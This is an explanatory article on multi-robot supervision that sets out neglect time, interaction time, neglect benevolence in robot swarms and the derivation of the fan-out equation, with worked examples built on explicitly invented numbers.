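# Neglect time, interaction time and the fan-out equation for multi-robot supervision

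## One operator and several robots: the problem and its basic terms

In human-robot interaction, fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. The operator works at a distance, following the robots on a screen and sending them commands. Each robot can carry on alone for a while, but eventually it reaches the end of its instructions, gets stuck or heads in a useless direction, and then it needs the operator again. If the operator can attend properly to only one robot at a time, fan-out depends on how long each robot can go without attention and how long the operator needs to get it going again. The fan-out equation estimates fan-out from these two durations.

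The question matters because remote robots have often needed more than one person each. According to *Teams*, a page of an online survey of human-robot interaction, an uninhabited aircraft typically takes at least two people, one to fly it and one to manage its cameras and sensors. Researchers disagree about how far that ratio can change. The roboticist Robin Murphy holds that a search and rescue robot needs at least two operators, because of the demands of the task, the shape of the machine and the need to protect the people who run it. Others think that one person could manage several robots if the robots were autonomous enough, though somebody else might still have to interpret the images. Still others consider the question badly posed for robots whose main job is to gather information. A middle position is to ask how many people a fixed number of robots requires. Fan-out addresses a narrower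 question than any of these, which is how many robots one person has enough attention to manage.

### Ways of controlling a robot

In this literature, teleoperation usually means that the operator steers a distant robot more or less continuously, for instance with a joystick. Like a car driver, the operator cannot look away for long. In supervisory control, the operator gives instructions only from time to time, and a computer controls the robot in between. Fan-out matters mainly in supervisory control, because a robot that needs steering every second leaves the operator no time for another.

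How long a robot can go between instructions depends partly on its autonomy. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use that word for the computer control that lets a robot act for a time without a person, including the rules that turn sensor readings into movement. The interface is the operator's software, which shows the state of the robot and its surroundings and sends commands to the robot. Crandall and colleagues treat the two as a single design, which they call an interaction scheme. If two operators use robots that can drive themselves to a point on a map, and one operator clicks on the map while the other types in coordinates, the autonomy is the same but the interaction schemes differ. The number of robots each operator could handle very likely differs too.

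### A robot among trees and rocks

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain the basic quantities using a small artificial world. A robot starts in the upper left corner and its target is in the lower right, with trees and rocks between them. The operator gives the robot a compass direction, and it drives that way until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. The robot also has an odometer, so the operator can set a distance after which it should pause for further instructions. Performance is the speed at which the robot moves toward the target, so a robot stopped in front of a tree has a performance of zero.

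Suppose the operator chooses a route of three straight legs, sets the direction and distance of the first, and lets the robot go. The operator can then do something else until the robot reaches the turn. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its expected performance falls below the performance threshold, the lowest level the designer will accept. Ideally, the neglect time here is the time the robot takes to reach the turn. In practice, the robot may drift left and run into a tree, or a faulty odometer may end the leg early or late. The definition therefore uses expected performance, and neglect time is an average over many such legs.

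Neglect time also depends on both the robot and its surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich point out that adding thousands of trees and rocks would not change how long the robot runs before it stops if the area grew in proportion, but packing the obstacles closer together would. A neglect time measured in an open field is therefore a poor guide to the same robot's neglect time in a thicket.

Once the robot has stopped, the interaction time is how long the operator takes to get it performing properly again. Very little of this time is spent pressing buttons. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do next, and expressing that plan as a command. Understanding the situation can be slow. An operator who drives using a camera on the front of the robot sees what is ahead, but has to remember, or find out again, what is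 beside and behind it. Expressing the plan also takes thought, because the operator wants the robot to go round the tree but has to enter a bearing and a distance.

Olsen and Goodrich mostly write of interaction effort, which they estimate indirectly, rather than directly measured interaction time, because an observer can't tell when a user has started thinking about a robot. They also tend to call neglect time "neglect tolerance". Crandall and colleagues adopt a later and more useful sense of neglect tolerance, in which it means both the neglect time and the interaction time for a chosen threshold.

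When there are several of these robots, each with its own target, the operator directs the first, then the second, then the third, and so on until the first one stops and needs a new direction. The fan-out is the number of robots the operator has set going by then, including the first. If the operator has time to instruct three others while the first is driving, the operator can run four. With a fifth, some robot would always be stopped in front of a tree, waiting its turn.

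### Why autonomy alone does not settle the number

More autonomy usually lengthens neglect time. If the robot can see well enough to steer around a single tree, it keeps driving where it used to stop. But a longer neglect time does not always let one person use more robots effectively.

The easiest way to lengthen neglect time is to slow the robot down. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can leave it alone for longer and supervise a larger team, but every robot arrives later. Whether this is a real improvement depends on the task. Olsen and Goodrich observe that a slower robot might be a very good solution if the purpose were to study the trees and rocks along the way. It also depends on the threshold, because a designer will miss the loss of speed if the threshold only requires the robot to keep moving, rather than to move towards the target at a certain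 speed.

Autonomy can also make a robot harder to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in predicate logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their properties. Such a robot might work for a long time without help by reasoning about the world. But the operator would have to describe both the world and the desired behaviour in logical formulas, which could easily take more time than the extra independence saves. Their other example is a laboratory robot that may run well by itself but needs new engineering and new code every time somebody wants it to do better. If this work counts as interaction, the robot may run unattended for only a small fraction of the hours people spend on it. This stretches the term somewhat, since the engineer who rewrites the code need not be the operator on shift, but the example is a good reason to count preparation time.

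Neglect time also depends on the operator's judgement. Operators who do not trust a robot step in sooner than they need to. Those who do not understand its abilities ignore them, do the planning themselves and set it cautious goals. Both habits make the robot's actual neglect time shorter than its engineering would permit. Sometimes the operator is right to step in early. A robot can be approaching its target quickly, and so appear effective by its own measure, while driving into a dead end that a person can see on the map.

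Autonomy has another drawback. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) gives the rule of thumb that the more autonomous a robot is, the fewer kinds of task it can handle. In the paper's fully autonomous mode, for example, the robot wandered about and built a map of its immediate surroundings. It could do this under a great deal of neglect, but it took no direction from anyone. One person could in principle look after many such robots, but it is less clear what the robots would accomplish.

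### Independent and homogeneous robots

The simplest form of fan-out assumes that the robots are independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and each robot's performance does not depend on the others'. Robots with separate targets in separate parts of the wood are nearly independent. Robots that all start from the upper left corner are not, because they run into each other. Two robots that could go after the same target are not independent either, because the second adds nothing if the first gets there. Olsen and Goodrich use cases like these to show that a task can have no useful work for additional robots even when the operator still has attention to spare.

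Robots are homogeneous here if they have the same autonomy and interface. One neglect time and one interaction time then describe them all. In a heterogeneous, or mixed, team, each robot has its own pair of times. Mixed teams are also harder on the operator, who has to adjust to different abilities as well as a different situation when switching robots.

Even for independent, homogeneous robots, fan-out is an upper bound. An operator doesn't have time to supervise more robots than that, and a real operator may manage fewer. The survey page *Teams* therefore treats fan-out as a guideline for designers, not as a way to determine during a mission when the system should take over more of the work.

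### Where the ideas came from

Most of this vocabulary took shape in the computer science department of Brigham Young University between about 2001 and 2005. Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen, Jacob Crandall and their colleagues were working on robots that had to find their way through buildings and mazes, with search and rescue as one intended use. In 2001 they had two small wheeled robots that one person could control from a laptop over a wireless link. The operator could switch each robot between several levels of autonomy, ranging from joystick driving, to following waypoints on a map, to the free wandering described above.

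The 2001 paper by Goodrich and colleagues introduced the neglect graph, a sketch of how a robot's effectiveness falls as the operator ignores it. They arrived at it through an older problem in robotics, the delay between sending a command to a distant machine and seeing the result. In a companion paper, also called *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich put the round trip at around 45 minutes for Mars, 5 seconds for the moon and half a second between their own laptop and robot. An operator who turns from one robot to another imposes a similar but voluntary delay on the first. Designs that help a rover work over a slow radio link should therefore also help when a robot's operator is busy.

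At that stage the graph was drawn without data. The group planned to collect the data by having people drive a robot around the top floor of their building while counting down from 3,653 in sevens. The arithmetic would draw attention away from the robot, and the experimenters could see how the driving changed. By 2003, Crandall and Goodrich were using such secondary tasks in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* to measure both the interface and the robot's tolerance of neglect. They held that a robot is only as intelligent as it is useful to the person working with it.

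Psychologists had been plotting performance against attention for decades before roboticists did. In 1975 Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow described a "performance-resource function", which relates how well a person does a task to the mental resources they give it (summarised in Smith (2003), *Course Handout*). Below some minimum nothing happens, then performance climbs with effort and eventually levels off. Navon and Gopher (1978), in *Interpretations of Task Difficulty in Terms of Resources*, developed the idea using economics, comparing mental effort to the hours of labour that go into making shoes. Crandall and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work but changed the horizontal axis from the amount of attention a task receives to the time since attention left the robot or returned to it.

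The change introduces the assumption that attention is either on a robot or off it. Psychologists have long debated whether attention works that way. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, describes several partly separate mental resources, which let a person combine a visual task with an auditory one more easily than two visual tasks. On that account, an operator doing sums aloud may not be neglecting the robot altogether. The all-or-nothing assumption fits better when the operator has to watch several robots on one screen.

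### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on fan-out comes from several kinds of work. Mathematical derivation shows how many robots an operator could serve if the neglect and interaction times were known and the assumptions about the team held. To measure those times, experimenters give an operator one robot and a distracting task, then record how the robot's performance falls while the operator is busy and recovers afterwards. Other experimenters give a person more robots than anyone could use and count how many are doing useful work at a given moment. This measures fan-out directly, but how long each interaction takes has to be inferred. Tests on whole teams compare the performance predicted from single-robot measurements with what people achieve when they run several robots at once. Field exercises and the records of working fleets show how many robots people supervise in practice, under conditions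 that no experimenter has arranged.

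## How performance falls during neglect and recovers with attention

A designer can read both neglect time and interaction time off a graph of one robot's performance. The graph joins the neglect impact curve, which shows performance while the operator is busy elsewhere, to the interface efficiency curve, which shows performance after the operator returns.

### Performance on two clocks

Crandall and Goodrich define performance as the work a robot is doing at a given moment divided by the most it could do. On a drive to a goal, a robot taking the best route at top speed has a performance of 1, a robot standing still has 0, and a robot driving the wrong way can go as low as −1. Performance varies between runs, even in the same building, because sensors misread, wheels slip and some operators are quicker than others. Crandall and Goodrich therefore treat it as a random process, a quantity that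 can take a range of values at each moment, and the two curves show its average.

During neglect, a robot's average performance follows the neglect impact curve, V_N(t_off), where t_off is the time since the operator's attention left the robot. When the operator returns, performance depends on the time on task, t_on, and on how long the robot went without attention, t_N. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, write this interface efficiency curve as V_S(t_on, t_N), so each length of neglect has its own recovery curve. After five seconds of neglect, a robot is probably still moving, and the operator remembers roughly where it was. After two minutes, it may be stuck in a corner that the operator has never seen. V_N and V_S also change with the complexity of the surroundings.

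### Expected shapes for different kinds of control

Crandall and Goodrich sketched the neglect curves they expected for three kinds of control. A teleoperated robot performs very well while the operator is steering it, but its curve drops almost vertically when the operator turns away. A robot that takes point-to-point commands, such as "turn left at the next intersection", has a sloping curve because it keeps working until it has carried out the command. A fully autonomous robot's curve is flat because it behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching.

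The flat line for full autonomy sits below the starting point of the teleoperation curve. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the state of the art in 2005, when a robot did less well on its own than with a person at the joystick. The method doesn't depend on this gap. If a robot drove as well alone as under a joystick, its flat line would be at the top of the graph, and the operator could leave it for any length of time. With the curves as sketched, the best kind of control depends on how long the operator will be away. Teleoperation is best when the absence is close to zero, full autonomy is best when it is very long, and point-to-point commands may be better than either in between.

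The recovery curves differ too. Under teleoperation, performance does not improve for a moment while the operator works out what the robot is facing. It then climbs fast because the robot responds to the joystick immediately. With point-to-point control, the operator gives one instruction and the robot begins to carry it out. Crandall and colleagues add a scripted scheme, in which the operator enters a series of points for the robot to follow. A script would probably take longer to enter and keep the robot going for longer afterwards. A fully autonomous robot that takes no direction has no meaningful recovery curve.

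### Why sudden stops average out to a slope

The sloping curve may seem odd for the robot among the trees and rocks, whose performance on any single leg is a step, high until it stops and zero afterwards. But the robot stops at a different time on each leg. If it has performance p while moving, and T is the time at which it stops, its average performance t seconds after the command is

V_N(t) = p × (the probability that T is greater than t).

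Olsen and Goodrich assume that the distance to an obstacle follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A few runs end early, most end near the mean and a few last longer, so average performance declines smoothly even though no individual run does. The decline is slow at first and steepest around the mean stopping time. If a moving robot is instead equally likely to stop in any given second, however long it has been moving, average performance decays exponentially, falling fastest at the start.

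Suppose two robots both perform at 0.8 while moving and run for 40 seconds on average before stopping. If the first robot's stopping times are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, its average performance falls to 0.6 after about 33 seconds. If the second robot's stopping times are exponential, its average performance reaches 0.6 after less than 12 seconds. A designer who knew only the mean time between stops could not tell which robot was safe to leave for half a minute.

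Neither robot ever performs at 0.4. When the average is 0.4, half the runs are still going at 0.8 and half have ended. For robots like these, a threshold on expected performance is therefore a limit on the chance of finding the robot idle. A robot that drifted gradually off course could produce the same average curve with every run at 0.4 at that point, which would be a different problem for the operator.

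### Turning a threshold into two times

Suppose an operator brings a robot to peak performance and then turns away. The neglect curve falls from that peak, and the designer draws a horizontal line across it at the performance threshold. The robot's performance becomes unacceptable where the curve meets the line, and Olsen and Goodrich take the neglect time directly from this crossing.

According to Crandall and colleagues, performance does not improve immediately when the operator's attention returns. It may keep falling during what they call the switching interval, while the operator comes to understand the robot's situation. The operator therefore has to return early enough to keep performance from falling below the threshold. Neglect time is the time from when the operator turns away to when they must return.

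From there the designer follows the recovery curve for that length of neglect. The curve starts at the robot's current performance level, dips during the switching interval and then climbs. The interaction time runs from the operator's return until the robot is back at its peak. Then the operator can leave again and the cycle repeats. As long as the surroundings stay the same on average, the robot's average performance over one cycle is also its average over a whole mission.

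Performance falls to a higher threshold sooner, so raising the threshold shortens the neglect time. It usually shortens the interaction time as well, because performance has not fallen as far. The operator makes more frequent, briefer visits, and the robot's average performance is higher. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich describe the same tradeoff in reverse, with a lower threshold reducing both the operator's workload and the robot's average performance. The curves show how each threshold affects workload and performance, but the designer still has to decide how much performance the task needs.

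If a robot's performance curve is flat and above the threshold, its neglect time has no limit. A robot whose flat curve lies below the threshold never performs well enough, with or without supervision. Under teleoperation, the curve falls so steeply that the switching interval alone can use up all the available time, leaving a neglect time of practically zero.

### What the operator does during the interaction time

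The recovery curve shows how long an interaction takes but not how that time is spent. Olsen and Goodrich divide the interaction into four parts: choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning, and giving the command.

An operator with only one robot spends no time choosing which robot to attend to. With several, the choice depends largely on how the interface presents them. Olsen and Goodrich compare the operator to a guard watching security cameras. If the screen cycles through the cameras in a fixed order, the guard makes no effort to choose but may miss a fast intruder. If it shows every camera at once, the guard can choose better but has to search, which takes longer with more cameras. Software can also pick the camera with the most movement. That saves effort, but on a windy night the guard sees mostly waving trees. Similarly, a system that ranks robots by lack of progress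 will keep bringing up a robot with a broken wheel, even though the operator would do better to abandon it.

How quickly an operator grasps a robot's situation depends heavily on the display. Crandall and Goodrich give the extreme case of an interface that describes the obstacles around a robot in text, which the operator has to read and turn into a mental picture before thinking about what to do. A display that shows every side of the robot should shorten this step. Automatic selection can lengthen it, because an operator who did not choose the robot may not know why it was selected. Olsen and Goodrich think that grasping the situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robots can do.

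Planning takes longer when the task is difficult or the operator is unsure what the robot can do, and the number of robots has little effect. The interface can help by suggesting a route, but bad suggestions distract the operator, and if the software always suggested the right route, the operator would have nothing to do. More capable robots are not always easier to plan for, because their response to an instruction is harder to predict.

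Giving the command means turning the plan into inputs the machine accepts. Olsen and Goodrich call this step the "gulf of execution", a term they borrow from Donald Norman, and think the interface should do much of the translation.

Choosing a robot and grasping its situation both become harder as the team grows, while planning and commanding stay much the same. An interaction time measured with one robot therefore leaves out some of the work that a team would create. Even the single-robot time varies with the kind of control. An operator using a joystick can start to improve the robot's performance after a glance in roughly the right direction. A robot that is standing still and waiting for a waypoint stays at zero performance until the operator has finished all four parts of the interaction.

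### A worked example with invented numbers

The following figures are invented, and describe no real robot. Performance starts at 0.8 and decays during neglect as

V_N(t) = 0.8 × exp(−t/40),

with t in seconds. When the operator returns, performance keeps falling along the same curve for 3 seconds. It then climbs by 0.05 per second until it is back at 0.8.

If the threshold is 0.4, the curve reaches it when exp(−t/40) equals one half, at t = 40 × ln 2, or about 27.7 seconds. Performance keeps falling for 3 seconds after the operator returns, so the operator has to be back at 24.7 seconds, which is the neglect time. The interaction time is those 3 seconds plus the 8 seconds it takes to climb from 0.4 to 0.8 at 0.05 per second, for a total of 11 seconds.

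With a threshold of 0.6, performance falls to the threshold at 40 × ln(0.8/0.6), about 11.5 seconds, and the neglect time is about 8.5 seconds. Performance then has to climb only 0.2, which takes 4 seconds, so the interaction time is 7 seconds. The table adds two more thresholds and the average performance over a full cycle.

| Threshold | Neglect time | Interaction time | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
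| 0.2 | 52.5 s | 15 s | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 24.7 s | 11 s | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 8.5 s | 7 s | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 s | 5 s | 0.75 |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the neglect time by about two thirds but the interaction time by only about a third. The last row looks so poor because the operator spends 3 seconds getting oriented on every visit, however little the robot has declined. At a threshold of 0.7, this switching interval takes up more than half of the interaction time. With a threshold above about 0.74, the robot would drop below it during the switching interval even if the operator turned back immediately, so no neglect time satisfies such a threshold.

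The 3 seconds belong to the interaction time because the operator is already occupied with this robot. Counting them as neglect would give a neglect time of 27.7 seconds and an interaction time of 8 seconds at the threshold of 0.4. The cycle would be just as long, but the operator would appear to have more time for other robots than they do.

The example assumes that longer neglect lowers the level from which recovery starts but does not change the 3-second switching interval or the speed of the climb. A real operator might need longer to get oriented after a minute away than after ten seconds, which would make the interaction times for the lower thresholds longer than those in the table.

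### When neglect helps

The method so far assumes that a robot's performance falls or stays level during neglect and improves with attention. Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can also lower a robot's performance. In Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich's simulated exploration task, performance peaked at a certain share of the operator's time, and further attention hindered the robot.

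Robot swarms are a more serious exception. A swarm's group behaviour emerges from local rules that many simple robots follow, such as matching their neighbours' direction. The group needs time to settle after a command. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that an operator may do better to wait before giving the swarm another command.

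In their experiment, 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots around an open area to find targets. When told to change direction, each robot turned to a heading that was off by a random amount, then corrected it by repeatedly averaging its heading with those of its neighbours. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together, which gave people a reason to keep the swarm together. When commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old, people waited longer between commands, giving about 18 on average compared with 28 without the delay. The swarm also held together better, with an average connectivity (a measure of how well the robots are linked) of 0.111 compared with 0.084.

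However, people found fewer targets with the delay, an average of 16.7 compared with 19.9 without it. The delay also made them steer by an old picture, so this does not show that waiting was harmful. When the screen predicted where the robots would be, people still gave only about 19 commands but found an average of 18.9 targets, not significantly different from the result without delay. The experiment does not show that waiting improved the search either. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, describe the early research as evidence that frequent commands lower performance. This experiment supports that for the cohesion of the swarm, but much less clearly for the number of targets found.

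The theoretical case is stronger. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the idea, proves that it occurs in a class of linear systems and gives an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) states the result for all stable linear time-invariant systems. These systems settle by themselves, and their rate of change is a fixed linear function of their present state and input.

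A robot can sometimes reach a new goal sooner if the operator delays the command. Suppose a robot slows down as it approaches its target, moving at a tenth of the remaining distance per second. It is heading for a post 10 metres away when the operator decides it should stop halfway. If the operator gives the new target immediately, the robot slows down early and takes about 39 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of it. If the operator waits, the robot reaches the halfway point after about 7 seconds, and a command at that moment keeps it there. The delay helps because the old course happens to pass through the new goal at a higher speed.

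Sycara reports similar effects in groups. In one example, an immediate command split the swarm and only 4 robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command was delayed. In another, where robots had to change formation, the best time for the command was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early. Some deadlines could be met only by delaying the command. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) write in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people can learn to come close to the best time, especially if the display shows the relevant state of the swarm. But Li, Nam and colleagues note in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that people almost always act too soon.

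An operator's attention can do harm by influencing the robots too strongly, as well as by being badly timed. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a swarm that chooses a site the way honeybees choose a nest, and placed traps around the best site. A simulated operator who didn't know about the traps kept directing robots towards that site. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots when the operator had little influence, and at least 80% when the operator had more.

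This makes neglect time harder to define. The time until performance drops below the threshold is a useful limit only if performance falls steadily, because then an earlier return is always safe. A swarm's performance may dip after a command, recover as the robots converge on a direction and decline again later. An operator who returned at the first dip would interrupt the swarm before it had settled. Such a system needs two limits, the earliest time a new command does no damage and the latest time performance is still acceptable. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) similarly keeps the two curves and treats neglect benevolence as a separate factor, which arises because a swarm needs time to stabilise before it is ready for another instruction.

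The formal result addresses a slightly different question, because it measures time from when the goal changes, not from when attention leaves. A swarm making steady progress towards its old goal can still benefit from a delay before it receives the new one. The proof rules out the general assumption that earlier service is always at least as good.

When an operator supervises several groups, one group's settling period need not be wasted, because the operator can attend to another group, though it is difficult to return at the right time. Kolling and colleagues expect neglect tolerance and fan-out to apply when the operator divides a swarm into groups that work independently, but not when the groups interfere with one another. The original definition remains reasonable for separate robots that stop at an obstacle and wait for help, because leaving a stuck robot alone for longer does not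 improve its performance.

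## Deriving the fan-out equation

For robots that stop and wait for help, a designer can use the neglect time (NT) and the interaction time (IT) alone to estimate how many robots one person can run. The designer reads both times off the performance curves for a chosen threshold. We can derive the estimate by counting how many visits to other robots fit into one robot's neglect time, or by adding up the share of the operator's time that each robot takes. The two methods give the same answer for identical robots but can give different answers for a mixed team.

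### Counting visits within one neglect time

Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003), in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, put the basic constraint simply: while an operator is servicing robot A, they are neglecting robot B. Suppose the operator looks after N identical robots, one at a time and always in the same order. As soon as they leave the first robot, its neglect time starts to run. They have to visit each of the other N − 1 robots before it runs out, and each visit takes IT. The operator can therefore manage the team if

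(N − 1) × IT ≤ NT,

which is the same as

N ≤ 1 + NT/IT.

The right-hand side is the fan-out, FO, which is also equal to (NT + IT)/IT.

Crandall and colleagues (2005) illustrate this with a neglect time long enough for three interactions, which allows a team of four. If NT were 35 seconds and IT 10 seconds, for example, the formula would give 4.5. With five robots, the operator would have to visit the other four within the neglect time, which would take 40 seconds. The operator can therefore run only four robots, with 5 seconds to spare in each round.

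The same formula can serve as a minimum. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a fleet of robot arms in which planning software runs each arm until it needs a person to demonstrate part of a task. To keep the person busy, the fleet needs at least 1 + R_H/R_T arms, where R_H is the rate at which the person completes demonstrations and R_T is the rate at which the software gets one arm ready for the next demonstration. Since R_H is 1/IT and R_T is 1/NT, this is again 1 + NT/IT. With fewer arms the person is sometimes idle, and with more the arms have to queue. If the times never vary, neither has to wait when the number of arms exactly equals the fan-out.

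### Shares of the operator's attention

Olsen and Goodrich reach the formula by a different route, through what they call robot attention demand. This is the share of the operator's time that one robot takes:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT).

A robot that needs 10 seconds of attention and then runs for 30 has an RAD of 0.25. A car has an RAD close to 1. The remainder, 1 − RAD, is the fraction of the operator's time that is free.

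The operator can spend free time on something other than robots. Olsen and Goodrich imagine someone who guides a robot through the trees while counting purple-tailed bullfinches. A better interface may not get the robot to its target any sooner, because the robot's speed is limited. But if the operator finds more bullfinches in the same time, the robot must need less attention.

If the operator spends the free time on more robots of the same kind, N of them take up N × RAD of the operator's time. This cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible N is

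FO = 1/RAD = (IT + NT)/IT.

The argument from shares uses only averages. If the robots together need more than all of the operator's time, the operator will fall behind. If they need less, the operator has enough time overall but may still not reach every robot when it needs help. The counting argument gives an actual schedule. This difference doesn't matter for identical robots with constant times, because an operator who visits them in turn always arrives in time if they need no more than all of the operator's time on average.

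### Fan-out for the invented robot

In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a threshold of 0.4 gives a neglect time of 24.7 seconds and an interaction time of 11 seconds. The fan-out is 1 + 24.7/11, or about 3.2, so the operator can run three robots. At a threshold of 0.6, the times are 8.5 and 7 seconds. The fan-out falls to about 2.2, so the operator can run two robots.

| Threshold | RAD | Free time with one robot | Fan-out | Whole robots |
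|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 78% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 69% | 3.2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 55% | 2.2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 32% | 1.5 | 1 |

The robot, interface and operator are the same in every row. A fan-out value therefore means little without its threshold, and a designer can raise the fan-out just by accepting worse performance.

Fan-out is the number of robots that an operator can keep above the threshold, which is not necessarily the number that gets the most work done. Suppose the operator in this example takes on a fourth robot with the threshold at 0.4, and keeps visiting the robots in turn, leaving each one when it is back at its peak. Each robot now goes without attention for about 41 seconds, and its performance drops to about 0.27, below the threshold, before it recovers. But the sum of the robots' average performances rises from 1.84 with three robots to 1.98 with four.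 A fifth robot raises it only to 2.01.

The result also depends on how the designer classifies the 3-second switching interval. If it counts as neglect, NT and IT at the threshold of 0.4 become 27.7 and 8 seconds, and the fan-out rises from 3.2 to about 4.5. The designer would then wrongly conclude that one person can run four robots, which would still need 44 seconds of the operator's attention in every 35.7-second cycle.

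This mistake is easy to make from the wording in Crandall and colleagues' 2005 paper. They say neglect time lasts until attention returns to the robot "and performance again climbs", which seems to include the switching interval. An experimenter who followed that wording, but also started timing the interaction when the operator turned back, would count the 3-second switching interval twice and get a fan-out of about 3.5. That still means three robots in this case, but with shorter interactions the same mistake could add a whole robot to the estimate.

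### Activity time and the number of robots at work

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, use a different equation:

FO = AT/IT.

AT is the activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives a new command. It can be longer than the neglect time because the operator may attend to a robot while it is working. For example, an operator who does not trust a robot's odometer may watch the robot to make sure it stops in the right place.

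To connect the two times, Olsen and Wood define the overlap, O, as the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active. This gives

AT = O × IT + NT,

and dividing by IT gives

FO = O + NT/IT.

The result equals 1 + NT/IT only if O is 1, meaning the robot keeps working throughout the interaction. If the robot stands still throughout, O is 0 and the activity-time equation gives NT/IT, which is one robot fewer.

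Olsen and Wood illustrate the extremes with a car and a factory robot. A car is nearly always moving while its driver steers, so O is about 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, so both equations give a fan-out of about 1. A factory robot does nothing while someone sets it up, so O is 0. After a day of setup, it may run for days or months. If it runs for 30 days, the activity-time equation gives a fan-out of 30 and the neglect-time equation gives 31. The difference is negligible in this case, but it matters for a robot that can be left only briefly.

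A robot that stops at each obstacle might take 10 seconds to instruct and then drive for 30. The neglect-time equation gives four such robots per operator, and the activity-time equation gives three. They differ because the first counts the whole team and the second counts only the robots that are driving, which is three at any moment while the fourth stands still and receives its instructions. In general, a full team has (NT + IT)/IT robots, or 1 + NT/IT, and each is active for AT out of every NT + IT seconds. Multiplying the size of the team by that fraction gives AT/IT, the average number of robots working at once.

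Olsen and Wood chose activity time because it was easier to observe than neglect time. They estimated fan-out by counting active robots, which fits this interpretation. A designer who needs to know how many robots to buy should use 1 + NT/IT.

Researchers still use the activity-time equation, though they don't always define activity time the same way. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, used it to choose fleet sizes for a study in which pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. They estimated that each drone would need about 5 seconds of attention for take-off after charging, once every 526 seconds. It would also need 51 seconds for a new route and 38 seconds of manual control after a positioning error, each 0.4 times per seven-minute session. Overall, a drone would need help every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives a fan-out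 of about 10.6.

Xu and colleagues call the 263 seconds the activity time, but they calculated it from the number of interactions per session. It therefore runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, which is NT + IT. The result is 1/RAD, the size of the team, whatever the drone does while the pilot attends to it. If the 263 seconds had been neglect time alone, the fan-out would have been 11.6. In the study, six experienced pilots worked with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the pilots could supervise 5 to 10 effectively. This is compatible with the estimate, but the fleet sizes were too far apart to test it closely.

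### Teams of unlike robots

A mixed team has no single NT and IT, so the question becomes whether one person can manage a particular set of robots. Crandall and colleagues answered it in 2003 by adding up the attention demands. One person can manage the team only if

RAD_1 + RAD_2 + … + RAD_N ≤ 1.

In 2005, Crandall and colleagues instead required each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to interact with every robot in the team. "Every robot" has to mean every other robot for the condition to agree with their formula for identical robots. The team is then feasible if, for each robot i, NT_i is at least the sum of the other robots' interaction times.

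The 2005 neglect-time test is stricter than the 2003 test: every team that passes it also passes the 2003 test, but not the reverse. If a team passes the 2005 test, each robot's NT + IT is at least S, the sum of all the interaction times. Each robot's RAD is then at most its own IT divided by S. Those fractions add up to 1, so the RADs add up to at most 1, and the team passes the 2003 test.

Suppose robot A has a neglect time of 10 seconds and an interaction time of 2 seconds, while robot B has a neglect time of 100 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds. Each takes a sixth of the operator's attention, so the demands add up to one third and the team passes the 2003 test. It fails the 2005 test because whenever the operator attends to B, A goes without attention for 20 seconds, twice its neglect time. A spends the last 10 of those seconds below the threshold, even if the operator serviced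 it immediately before turning to B.

The operator could avoid this by working on B for 10 seconds, spending 2 seconds on A and then finishing B. That may work if B needs a list of waypoints, though the list takes longer if the operator has to work out where they had got to. It doesn't work if the operator is steering B through a doorway by joystick, because they can't leave halfway. The 2003 test is adequate when the operator can interrupt an interaction at any point without losing time.

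The 2005 test has the opposite weakness. It treats the operator as having to visit all the other robots before returning to the first, but a robot with a long neglect time does not need a visit in every round. For example, the same robot A could be teamed with two robots, B and C, that each have a neglect time of 100 seconds and an interaction time of 8 seconds. Servicing both takes 16 seconds, so A fails the test. But the operator can go from A to B, back to A, then to C and back to A. A never waits more than 8 seconds, B and C wait only 12, and no interaction is interrupted. A team that passes the 2005 test is therefore feasible, and one that fails the 2003 test is not. If a team passes the 2003 test but fails the 2005 test, a designer has to look for a schedule.

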